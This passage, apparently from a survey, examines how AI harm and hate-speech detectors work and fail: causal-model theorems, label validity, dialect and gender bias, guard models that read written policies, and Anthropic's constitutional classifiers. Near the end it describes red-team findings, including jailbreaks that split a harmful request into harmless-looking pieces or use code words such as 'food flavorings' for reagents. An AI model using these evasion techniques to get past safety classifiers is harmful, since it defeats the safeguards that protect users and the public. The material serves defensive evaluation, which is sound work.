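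Even when the conditions hold, the theorem shows only that someone could reconstruct a causal model from the system's decisions. An enormous table listing the best decision rule for every shift would allow this reconstruction, though no part of the table would resemble a diagram of causes. The theorem therefore supports the idea that an outsider could find a theory of harm by studying what a detector does, but it does not show whether the detector's internal states represent one.

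The recovered model would also describe how posts get their labels. It might include what writers intend, which words they choose and how annotators react to those words. It could correctly predict that a post would lose its "harmful" label if someone removed the victim's name. Such predictions help people know when a cue will stop working. But if the annotators were prejudiced, an accurate model would describe the effects of their prejudice without marking them as errors. A theory of harm has to give reasons why some labels are right, and those reasons are not among the causes of the labels.

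Finally, the theorem assumes a fixed score function. When a company decides that mocking a public figure no longer counts as harassment, the right verdicts change even if the posts stay the same. The converse theorem helps somewhat, because a system with a complete causal model could find the best decision rule for any new score that depends on the variables in the model, but somebody has to supply that score. A causal model can help predict whether a post will humiliate a politician, but not decide whether that should count as harassment. Some guard models receive revised definitions in writing, as "Detectors that read a written policy" describes.

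The theorem's condition that decisions don't affect what determines their score is a smaller problem. It fits a test on stored posts better than a filter in use, because users reword posts that the filter blocks. According to Yamin and colleagues, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to decisions that do affect their surroundings. "Reward models and the pressure of optimisation" covers the more extreme case of a model trained against the detector's score.

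### When one rule is enough

The other condition, that no single rule is best everywhere, fails for some harm detectors. Richens and Everitt show that it fails whenever a system observes everything that its score depends on, apart from its own decision. Suppose the visible text alone determines the label, so annotators always give the same text the same verdict. The best rule is then to return that verdict. This rule remains perfect if only the mix of texts changes, so a detector that follows it needs no model of why the mix changed.

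If the label means only "contains this slur", for example, a word list is right on every platform and in every year. Redwood's injury label was almost as stable, because it depended on the most natural reading of the text. The sentence about dropping a baby would describe an injury in any collection of stories. One rule would have been enough, but the classifier failed on such sentences because it had not learned that rule.

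An imperfect detector can still lose accuracy when the mix of posts changes. Suppose it is right on 99% of plainly worded posts and 60% of veiled ones. If 95% of posts are plainly worded, its accuracy is about 97%. If half are veiled, accuracy falls below 80%, even though no post's label has changed and the detector is no worse at either kind. The remedy is to learn the existing rule better, perhaps from more examples of veiled posts, and this may not involve learning about causes.

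The slur example might also be a case of this kind. The slur alone does not determine the label, but the whole post may if the other words show whether the writer is attacking someone or joking with friends. A detector that learned to read those words could use the same rule in both years, so it would not need the causal model that a detector seeing only the slur needs to cope with the change. The causal theorems do not show whether such a rule would amount to a theory of harm.

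Sometimes even a careful reading of the input is not enough to judge harm. Two people can post identical words, one as a member of the insulted group and one as an outsider. In Choi and Kwon's scenarios, too, the proposed action alone did not settle the verdict. In cases like these, the best verdict on the visible input depends on hidden facts and how common they are, so the theorem can apply.

### Agents with longer goals

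Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related theorem about agents that pursue many different goals in one unchanging environment. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent has to handle goals made up of as many as *n* sub-goals, and its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

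√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a 50% chance and an agent that always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 when *n* is 51 and at most 0.05 when *n* is 201.

The proof again relies on a switch in the agent's choice. The investigator gives the agent a choice between making the event happen at most *k* times in a series of attempts and making it happen more than *k* times. If the event has a 30% chance and there are 100 attempts, a good agent will choose "at most *k*" when *k* is well above 30 and "more than *k*" when it is well below. The investigator can work out the probability from the value of *k* at which the agent switches.

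Richens and colleagues also show that this fails for agents with only immediate goals, which they must achieve with their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices place no useful limits on any of the probabilities, because they show only which action is more likely to succeed, not how likely it is to succeed.

A harm detector that judges one post at a time resembles an agent with only immediate goals. Each verdict is scored separately, so the detector can be accurate in one setting without modelling how the world develops. An investigator can still use the 2024 theorem to extract a causal model from one-step decisions by varying the environment instead of the goal. Richens and colleagues note that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. An agent can plan for any goal without encoding which of two simultaneous variables influences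 the other, but it may need that information when somebody interferes with one of them.

Later papers relax the assumptions about agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and sometimes act at random, and requires them to master far fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires agents to do well only on average, which is closer to how people measure detectors.

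Nayebi treats each prediction as a bet between two outcomes. Suppose an agent's chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance by 2%. If one side of the bet wins 90% of the time, the agent can pick the wrong side only about 2% of the time. If the better side wins just 51% of the time, the agent can pick the wrong side about half the time with the same shortfall. An agent with a good average must therefore make the distinctions that affect its score a lot, but not those that affect it little or that the tasks never test. The detector that let through jokes about a sixth ethnic group had been tested only on jokes about the other five.

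Nayebi also proves that this kind of knowledge does not extend to counterfactuals in general. An agent's choices can show what would happen if somebody took a given action, but not what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. The comparative account of harm depends on the latter.

Even the weaker kind of knowledge is likely to be patchy. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suboptimal agent that chooses its actions only from the current state and goal cannot meet any fixed standard on goals of every length. The paper proposes certifying separate pieces of an agent's knowledge instead. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, its choices must reflect roughly the right probability for that transition, even if it is badly wrong about others. The procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can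 check only transitions whose probabilities the tester already knows.

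## What the labels measure

As the last section explained, a detector that scores well by matching labels will reproduce its annotators' systematic mistakes. Whether it measures harm therefore depends on whether the labels do. Social scientists have long worked on this kind of problem because they often measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class.

### Scores rest on assumptions

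Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied social scientists' methods to computer systems. They call the property someone wants to measure a construct. Nobody can directly observe a construct like socioeconomic status, so people infer it from things they can observe, such as income. The inference always involves assumptions. Even measuring height requires assumptions about whether shoes and hair count, and whether standing height is relevant for a person who uses a wheelchair. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) includes the toxicity of language among the constructs that nobody can observe directly.

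A wrong assumption can do damage even if the predictions are accurate. Some American health systems choose patients for extra care using software that treats a patient's future costs as a measure of need. But Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with similar needs, because they had less access to care. In one system that Jacobs and Wallach discuss, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Even perfect cost predictions would have ranked patients wrongly by need. The label "hateful" may be a similarly imperfect measure of hatefulness.

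Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, each of which raises a question about a hate speech score. Do the scores look plausible (face validity)? Do they cover everything that makes speech hateful, including veiled contempt (content validity)? Do they agree with measures that researchers have already validated (convergent validity)? Are they unaffected by unrelated things such as dialect (discriminant validity)? Do they predict related facts, such as whether the targets complain (predictive validity)? Do they support well-founded hypotheses about hate speech (hypothesis validity)? What happens to people when somebody acts on the scores (consequential validity)?

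High accuracy on held-out examples resolves few of these questions. Agreement between detectors can mislead too. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and counts arrests as crimes. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that count arrests, even though all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest.

On this view, reading a score as a measure of hatefulness requires assuming something about what hatefulness is. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, go further, arguing that every moderation system embodies a theory of what harm looks like. Their claim is easy to accept if the theory can be in the developers' document or the annotators' habits, but it doesn't imply that a network's internal states represent harm.

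The assumption can also be minimal. Suppose a developer counts a post as hateful if two out of three annotators call it hateful. This rule can label a new post only by asking three annotators again, and it doesn't explain their answers. A detector trained on these labels predicts what annotators will call hateful, so it detects hatefulness only as well as they do. Revealing the difference between what they call hateful and what is hateful takes outside evidence, not more labels from the same annotators. Such evidence could be test cases that experts wrote to fit a definition, or facts that the annotators didn't know.

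A measurement may also work better for some groups than for others. Measurement invariance means that an instrument measures the same construct in the same way for every group. Suppose a site has 1,000 hateful posts about women and 1,000 about Muslims, and a detector catches 900 of the first and 980 of the second. Although it catches 94% overall, a researcher who counted its flags would conclude that Muslims receive about 9% more abuse than women, when they receive the same amount.

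### One definition or many opinions

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways to instruct annotators. Prescriptive instructions give one definition, which annotators must apply even if they disagree with it. Descriptive instructions ask annotators for their own views. A company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how opinions vary needs descriptive ones. Redwood's injury labels were prescriptive. According to Röttger and colleagues, most developers of language datasets had chosen neither approach, so their labels neither recorded the range of opinion nor followed one definition consistently.

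They tested the difference by giving the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 annotators. The first group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question with only a short definition. The table below gives the annotators' average agreement and Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

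| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa is (*P* − *C*) / (1 − *C*), where *P* is the actual agreement and *C* is the agreement expected if annotators chose labels at random but used each one as often as they actually did. In the first group, *C* is about 67%, so an agreement of 73.9% is only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If a shared outlook unites a moral category, as McDowell suggested, these annotators shared rather little of that outlook.

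Annotators given the short definition agreed with each other no more than those giving personal views, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets divided them. A developer who writes a one-sentence definition of hate speech may therefore believe that the labels follow it when the annotators are using their own definitions. Detailed guidelines can get annotators to apply the same rule, but if the rule is bad, they will agree on the wrong labels.

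Even when guidelines are good, little of their content reaches the labels. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on for each example. If one post breaks a rule against slurs and another breaks a rule against threats, the network receives the same label for both. If it learns to distinguish the two violations, it does so without help from the label.

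### Stereotypes and dialect

Annotators' prejudices, as well as their opinions, can affect their labels. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, asked 857 American adults to rate the warmth and competence of eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims and liberals. The participants then read a short definition of hate speech and labelled 56 social media posts mentioning these groups. They labelled about 3% more of the posts about a group as hate speech for each extra point of competence they gave it on an eight-point scale, which compounds to about 23% from the bottom of the scale to the top. Warmth ratings made no clear difference.

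The effect may be smaller for clear cases, because Davani and colleagues chose posts that expert annotators had already disagreed about. They also found that a neural network trained on experts' labels made errors associated with stereotypes in ordinary language. This fits the idea that detectors learn stereotypes, but the network could have learned them from its labels or from its pretraining text.

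As Sabadin and colleagues recount, Maarten Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that hate speech detectors were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in. The wording was the same, so the labels depended partly on what annotators knew. In 2022 Sap's team reported that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

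The problem persists in later detectors. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used open model, scored text in African American English 1.8 times higher for toxicity on average than text in standard American English, and 8.8 times higher for "identity hate". These averages can reflect differences in topic as well as dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews evidence that the bias extends beyond moderation. Toxicity and quality filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from language models' training text, and reward models often score other varieties of English higher.

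Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current guard models, on hateful sentences and similarly worded harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system separated the two kinds of sentence less well than an individual native speaker did. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues attribute both false alarms and missed abuse to a reliance on wording rather than on what a message does. Their test supports the claim that current systems rely on wording, but they have not yet tested whether a detector built around behaviour, such as asking a child for secrecy, would perform more evenly across languages.

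### Perspective API

Perspective API became the standard tool for measuring toxicity in research. Jigsaw, part of Google, launched it in 2017 as a free service that takes a short text and returns a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw will close it at the end of December 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers came to depend on it.

At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times used it in their comment sections. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other detectors, 61 used it to evaluate language models or search for their weaknesses, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussions, and 29 used it to filter the text that language models learn from. The other 18 were critiques.

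Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this left toxicity "too vague to validate". The definition implies that toxicity drives people away, but in one experiment, removing toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time on the site. The same comment may repel some readers and attract others, so its effect doesn't depend on the text alone. Perspective also scored comments for threats, insults, profanity and other attributes. Jigsaw defined each in a single sentence and did not explain how they related to toxicity or whether the list was complete.

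Jigsaw's public definition required a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave, but the instructions to annotators let them label a comment toxic for either reason. Annotators could therefore apply the label to a cheerful insult between friends that nobody minded, or to a polite comment so tedious that it drove people out of a discussion. Neither comment is toxic under the public definition, so a network that learned these labels perfectly would measure something different from what its users had read about.

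Researchers then broadened the construct further by using toxicity scores to study hate speech, political incivility and the safety of language models. The scores matched human judgements of incivility poorly on tweets by members of the US Congress. Their best F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of uncivil tweets that are flagged, was 0.33 out of 1.

The scores also changed over time as Jigsaw retrained the model, without numbering its versions. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark. Jacobs and Wallach would call this a lack of test-retest reliability, since the prompts had not changed.

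Some developers used Perspective both to filter a language model's training text and to grade the model. If the filter wrongly removed text in African American English, the model would learn less of that dialect, and a grader with the same bias could not reveal the loss.

These criticisms apply much more to research than to comment moderation. A newspaper's moderators can read a flagged comment before they delete it, so a vague score may still save them time. Hartmann and colleagues accept that they may have overlooked settings where Perspective worked well. Jigsaw published far more about its failures than competitors did about theirs. Perspective also outperformed academic hate speech detectors on real-world data, although it did badly in absolute terms.

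### Swapping the target of an insult

A detector can agree closely with its labels and still fail at measurement invariance. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test suite that makes such failures easier to find. Ordinary test data often has the same gaps as the training data, so the team wrote short cases to test 29 separate abilities. One is distinguishing a slur used as an attack from the same slur used with affection or pride by the people it usually insults. The first four detectors they tested classified only about 18% to 40% of these harmless uses correctly, but they almost never mistook harmless swearing for hate.

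Many HateCheck cases come from templates with a slot for the name of a group. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) used the 421 templates that exist in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. HateCheck labels 325 of these templates hateful and 96 non-hateful, whichever group they name. Wang and Song asked four current language models to classify every version and give a brief reason. On HateCheck as a whole, all four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful cases and on non-hateful cases) above 0.95.

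To compare groups fairly, Wang and Song calculated an excess error for each template. For women, this is the model's error on the version about women (1 if wrong, 0 if right) minus its average error on the other six versions. If the model missed only the version about women, the excess is 1. If it also missed the version about immigrants, the excess is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. They averaged the excess errors over all the hateful templates.

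Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. The gap was 1.6 points for GLM-5.3-Flash. It was 0.6 points for MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which could be chance. Hy4 also missed hateful statements about immigrants 2.9 points more often. Its 32 misses about women included the plainly hateful "Women are just so sickening".

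An average can hide gaps of this size. Women were one of seven groups, so a gap of 8.3 points lowers the share of hateful statements caught across these templates by only about 1.2 points, and balanced accuracy by about 0.6 points.

The same method showed that most of a gap between groups in GLM's error rates came from the mix of test cases. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which GLM handles badly and HateCheck includes only for some groups. On identical templates, the gap was 3.6 points.

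### Different reasons for the same words

The models' explanations changed along with their verdicts. In Hy4's explanations, "I really can't stand women like you" was personal dislike of a specific individual, but the same sentence about trans people was aversion to a group. In GLM's, a threat to murder "that woman" was a hyperbolic expression of frustration, but the same threat against "that trans person" was an explicit threat of violence.

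Wang and Song looked for this contrast in templates where a model missed the version about women but caught the version about another group. They counted a template if the model's reason for the miss denied that a group was the target or described the hostility as personal, and at least one reason for a correct verdict mentioned protected status. They found this in 22 of 30 templates for Hy4, 9 of 16 for DeepSeek, 4 of 6 for GLM and neither of the 2 for MiniMax. The counts are rough because a program classified the reasons by searching for set phrases.

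To check whether the models had lacked a clear definition, Wang and Song repeated the test after adding to the prompt HateCheck's definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. The gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither fall was statistically significant. The definition may have helped a little, since the data are compatible with a fall of up to about four points, but it did not close either gap. DeepSeek used the definition's wording to explain one miss, writing that the threat against a woman did not target her as a member of a protected group.

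The models did use the definition, though. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 now missed 13 statements about immigrants that it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list. So Hy4 followed the definition in leaving out immigrants, but kept its own reading of hostility to women, whom the definition includes.

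Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a stranger, while "that trans person" or "that Muslim" draws attention to a characteristic the speaker didn't need to mention. Someone hearing a threat against "that woman" might reasonably suspect a private quarrel. Changing only the group can therefore change the most natural reading of a sentence, even though HateCheck gives every version the same label. But this doesn't explain the miss on "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

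The stated reasons also don't describe a rule that the models follow consistently. All four models misclassified the same 26 HateCheck cases, whereas independent errors would have produced about three shared mistakes. In 24 of the 26, the models labeled abuse of individuals or unprotected groups, such as "You are human garbage," as hate speech. So Hy4 sometimes labeled purely personal abuse as hate speech, even though its stated reason for not flagging hostility to women was that a remark was personal.

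Wang and Song treat the reasons as the standards a model presents to a human reviewer, without assuming that they reveal what produced the verdicts, a question covered in "Finding out what a detector represents". The reasons are enough to show that the stated standards vary with the target, so an auditor knows where to look, but they don't establish that the models' internal concept of hate speech changes from group to group.

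All four models come from Chinese companies, and the test sentences are short, artificial and in English, so the gap may differ for other models and for real posts. In HateCheck's first tests in 2021, detectors based on a much older kind of language model already showed a similar weakness on sentences about women.

### A checklist instead of one verdict

Another approach is to build parts of a theory of hate speech into the detector. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) replaces the question "Is this hate speech?" with ten narrower ones, drawn from the definitions of international organisations and social media companies. They include whether a text targets a protected group, uses a slur, dehumanises people or threatens them, and whether the speaker endorses the message or is quoting it. A language model answers each question separately with yes or no. A decision tree, a short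 flowchart learned from labelled examples, then turns the answers into a verdict.

The team compared this with fine-tuning, which trains the language model further to predict the labels directly. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B, the largest of the eight language models they tested with both methods. "Other" is the average over the four collections that the detector was not trained on.

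| Training collection | Checklist, same collection | Fine-tuned, same collection | Checklist, other | Fine-tuned, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.846 | 0.913 | 0.870 | 0.889 |
| HateXplain | 0.837 | 0.915 | 0.883 | 0.864 |
| Stormfront | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.846 | 0.862 |

Across the eight models and three training collections, fine-tuning won 23 of the 24 comparisons when tested on the collection used for training and tied the other. On other collections, fine-tuning won 16 comparisons and the checklist won eight. The checklist won five of eight after training on HateXplain and none after training on Measuring Hate Speech.

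Girón and colleagues instead emphasise performance on other collections as a percentage of performance on the original one. The checklist usually does better by this measure, but a low original score raises the percentage. When the smallest model was trained on Measuring Hate Speech, its checklist version scored 0.642 on that collection and averaged 0.684 on the others, so it kept more than 100% of its performance. The fine-tuned version kept a smaller percentage but averaged 0.851 on the others. The results support the claim that the checklist loses less performance when the data change, but they don't show that a detector with an explicit theory will usually be more accurate after the change.

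The checklist also beat asking the same language model directly whether a text was hate speech, often by a wide margin. On HateXplain, for instance, Gemma's AUC rose from 0.605 to 0.802. The improvement may not come only from splitting up the question, because the checklist also used a tree trained on labels from other collections and included explanations and examples for each question.

The definitions that inspired the learned flowcharts treat a protected target as essential to hate speech, but the question of whether a text has one had little influence on the flowcharts' verdicts. Dehumanisation, threats and slurs mattered far more. Girón and colleagues suggest that the question is redundant because dehumanising language nearly always has a target. This may be true of their data, but a flowchart without that question could misclassify a vicious private quarrel as hate speech.

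People can follow the checklist's steps, which makes its errors easier to discuss, though not always to settle. In one post, the checklist found a racial slur and dehumanising language and classified the post as hate speech, but the dataset labelled it harmless. The team considers the label a clear mistake. Yet the post has features of African American English, whose speakers often use that word among themselves, so the annotators may have been right. The checklist shows which answers led to the classification, but not whether they are correct. A model that treats hostility to women as personal could also answer the question about protected targets inconsistently.

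Checklists may also find more violations than people do when they judge directly. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, made up simple rules for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments. Some participants said whether certain features were present, such as obscene language in a comment, and the researchers then worked out whether the item broke the rule. Others saw the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. The two methods are logically equivalent, but the first found more violations in all four settings, by up to 20 percentage points. Models trained on the first method's labels also predicted too many violations. People may be more lenient in doubtful cases when they know they are judging somebody's conduct.

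The finding doesn't transfer directly to xList-Hate, because a language model answers its questions and the flowchart learns from people's overall verdicts. The flowchart could therefore correct for a model that generally answers yes too often. But its only input is ten yes-or-no answers, so it must give the same verdict on any two texts with the same answers, even if a person would excuse one and not the other.

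### Is agreement with people enough?

Someone who runs an online forum might consider much of this irrelevant. The tool's job is to make the decisions the forum's moderators would make if they had time to read everything. If it does that, the forum's owner may not care what hatefulness really is. Balagopalan and colleagues take a similar view of systems meant to automate human judgement. They say the correct label for these systems is arguably the one people give when they judge directly whether something breaks the rule.

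An individual user who wants to stop seeing something does not have to prove that it is harmful. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) describes a filter that lets users block or unblock a category of content by giving a language model a single example or definition. The filter still has to predict what people want, which is harder outside the laboratory. With one set of examples, its F1 score fell from 88.7% on standard test data to 79.5% on posts from the social network Mastodon. The score rose to 87.5% when the researchers used Mastodon posts as examples and added reasons for their labels.

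The identity-swap study is evidence against relying on average agreement, but agreement with people could still be the right goal. HateCheck's human-checked labels mark the missed statements about women as hateful, so missing them means disagreeing with people. An operator who measured agreement separately for each group would find the gap.

Dialect is a harder problem for the agreement view, because the annotators in Sap's experiment gave different labels once they knew the probable dialect. A detector can't agree with both sets of labels. An operator who prefers the second set has to hold that a speaker's dialect affects what the words mean and therefore whether they are offensive, which is already a small part of a theory of offensiveness. The operator also has to decide whose agreement counts, and whether to ask annotators which features a text has or whether it breaks the rule.

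How valid a detector needs to be also depends on what people claim its scores measure. Zhang and colleagues' filter counts toxicity, spam and negative sentiment as "harmful", and its training examples of negative sentiment are unfavourable film reviews. The filter could suit a user who wants a more cheerful feed. But if a researcher used it to report how much harmful content Mastodon carries, the total would include posts by people who were merely sad or disappointed.

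## Detectors that read a written policy

Most of the detectors described so far, including Redwood's, learned only from labels, without receiving the definition their developers wanted them to apply. Some guard models take a written policy as input, so a developer can try to change what they flag by editing the policy. Several teams have tested whether the verdicts change to match.

### Built-in lists and supplied policies

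A fixed-taxonomy guard model learns a list of harms in training and applies that list wherever it runs. Meta's Llama Guard models are the best-known examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier like this has to infer the policy behind its labels from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. The Canberrans' learner works from examples in much the same way.

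A list of harms that suits one setting may miss most of what matters in another, so a detector's good record under one set of rules is poor evidence of how it will do under another. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 real policy documents, had language models write examples that broke or respected the rules, and tested 19 guard models on them. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 65.9 out of 100 under the rules of online communities such as Reddit, but only 5.3 under the European Union's AI Act, where it caught 3.8% of the violations. It may still do its own job well, because its built-in list is not the AI Act's.

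OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy and some content and returns a verdict with written reasoning. A gaming forum could use it to flag posts about cheating, which a general list of harms is unlikely to include.

This approach still depends on labels. OpenAI developed it in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner and trained the tool by rewarding verdicts that matched experts' judgements about how policies applied. The tool learned from these labels how to apply policies in general, so a new policy doesn't need new labels.

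OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which models received several policies at once, and an example counted as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. The larger model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, got 46.3% of the examples right, against 32.5% for the model it was built from. This standard is strict, since a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, independently, would get only 47% of the examples right. But OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so reading the policy makes a guard model more flexible but not necessarily more accurate.

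### SingGuard step by step

*SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of guard models that read a written policy, developed by the Chinese company Ant Group. The operator supplies a list of rules and the content to be checked, which can be a user's question, an image, a chatbot's answer or a combination of these. Content that breaks none of the rules counts as safe, even if most people would call it harmful.

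In fast mode, the model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and the title of the rule that the content breaks, if any. This takes 0.43 seconds on average. In slow mode, it also starts with a one-word verdict, then describes the content and goes through the rules one at a time, marking each as hit, not hit or not applicable. It then gives a final answer, which can reverse the initial verdict. This takes 7.28 seconds.

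A hybrid mode chooses between answering immediately and going through the rules. Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60 as its first word and "safe" a probability of 0.05. Its confidence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or about 92%. If that exceeds a threshold the operator sets, the model stops there. Otherwise it goes through the rules. The hybrid mode takes 0.67 seconds on average.

A guard model trained on fixed labels can learn to associate certain content with "unsafe" and ignore the policy in its input. Bai and colleagues therefore kept the content the same, edited the rules and worked out the correct label again. For example, if a rule against pictures of weapons gained an exception for museums, a picture of a sword in a museum display case would change from unsafe to safe. Language models proposed many of the new rules, and other models checked them.

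In slow mode, once the model had output "unsafe", its reasoning might only justify that word. In the last stage of training, Bai and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for its final answer but excluded the first word from the update. Four-fifths of the reward depended on choosing correctly between safe and unsafe, and the rest on naming the right rule.

They then tested the models on 2,000 examples in which the supplied rules differed from the built-in list. The table compares SingGuard in slow mode with Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model that also handles images. Each row covers 500 examples.

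| Verdict under the built-in list | Supplied rules | Correct verdict | Qwen3-VL-8B | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | A new rule forbids it | Unsafe | 52.4% | 75.8% |
| Safe | A new rule forbids it | Unsafe | 38.0% | 57.0% |
| Safe | No rule forbids it | Safe | 94.4% | 91.6% |
| Unsafe | No rule forbids it | Safe | 73.8% | 72.2% |

SingGuard's average accuracy was 74.2%, against 64.7% for the general model. The rows also give a rough measure of how much the built-in list still influences verdicts. In the first two rows, the model has to apply a new rule, and SingGuard did so 19 percentage points more often when the built-in list already prohibited the content. In the last two, no supplied rule applies, and SingGuard was again 19 points more accurate when the correct verdict matched the built-in list. The gaps for the general model were 14 and 21 points. So SingGuard became much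 better at enforcing new rules, but the old list seems to influence its verdicts about as much as before. Some of these gaps may come from the content, since each row uses different examples.

### Turning written rules into training data

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers learn from training examples that the developers produce using a written "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A change to the constitution therefore affects a classifier's verdicts only after retraining.

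In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) use chemical weapons as an example. Their constitution permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model not trained to refuse harmful requests writes questions in both categories, then answers them. Another model removes any refusals. The team then translates and rewords the examples, disguises some with known tricks for evading safeguards, and has a model invent new attacks.

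Each of these examples comes from a known category, so people don't have to label them one by one. But the model that writes them has to interpret the rule correctly. If it counted bleach as a "restricted chemical", the classifier would learn to block questions about cleaning.

Listing what is permitted matters as much as listing what is restricted. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a freely available classifier of this kind and says that a list of topics, unlike a constitution, "does not specify a decision boundary". The classifier's constitution also names legitimate contexts, such as journalism and support for victims. The developers use these to create harmless examples that share a topic and vocabulary with harmful ones but differ in intent.

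Anthropic's first version had one classifier for questions and another for answers. As the chatbot wrote each word or piece of a word, the answer classifier predicted whether the whole answer would turn out to be harmful, and it could stop the answer partway. The main part of its training penalty was the one Redwood used, summed over every point in the answer.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their classifiers. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that reliably extracts detailed harmful information on nearly every question in a field. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical for ordinary use. A chatbot protected by a later version refused over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers. The later version raised the refusal rate in ordinary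 traffic by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7%.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme turned up one universal jailbreak and further testing revealed two broad weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and have the chatbot reassemble them. They could also have it use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. An answer about food flavorings looks harmless to a classifier that sees only the answer, just as the proposed action in Choi and Kwon's scenarios looked harmless without the state of the server.

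The new version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), therefore judges answers together with the questions. This more than halved the number of successful attacks but increased computation by half. To reduce the computation, Anthropic added a probe, a small classifier that uses the chatbot's internal activity. The probe screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger system. In a month of use, the whole system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, and it adds about 1% to computation. Over 1,700 hours of testing, attackers made 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak.

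These are strong results for a detector that learned from written rules. They mainly concern how well the system withstands attacks on a narrow range of dangerous subjects, where a question about weapons chemistry is usually easy to tell from a homework question. They are not evidence that a classifier could learn a contested category such as harassment equally well.

### Removing and shuffling the rules

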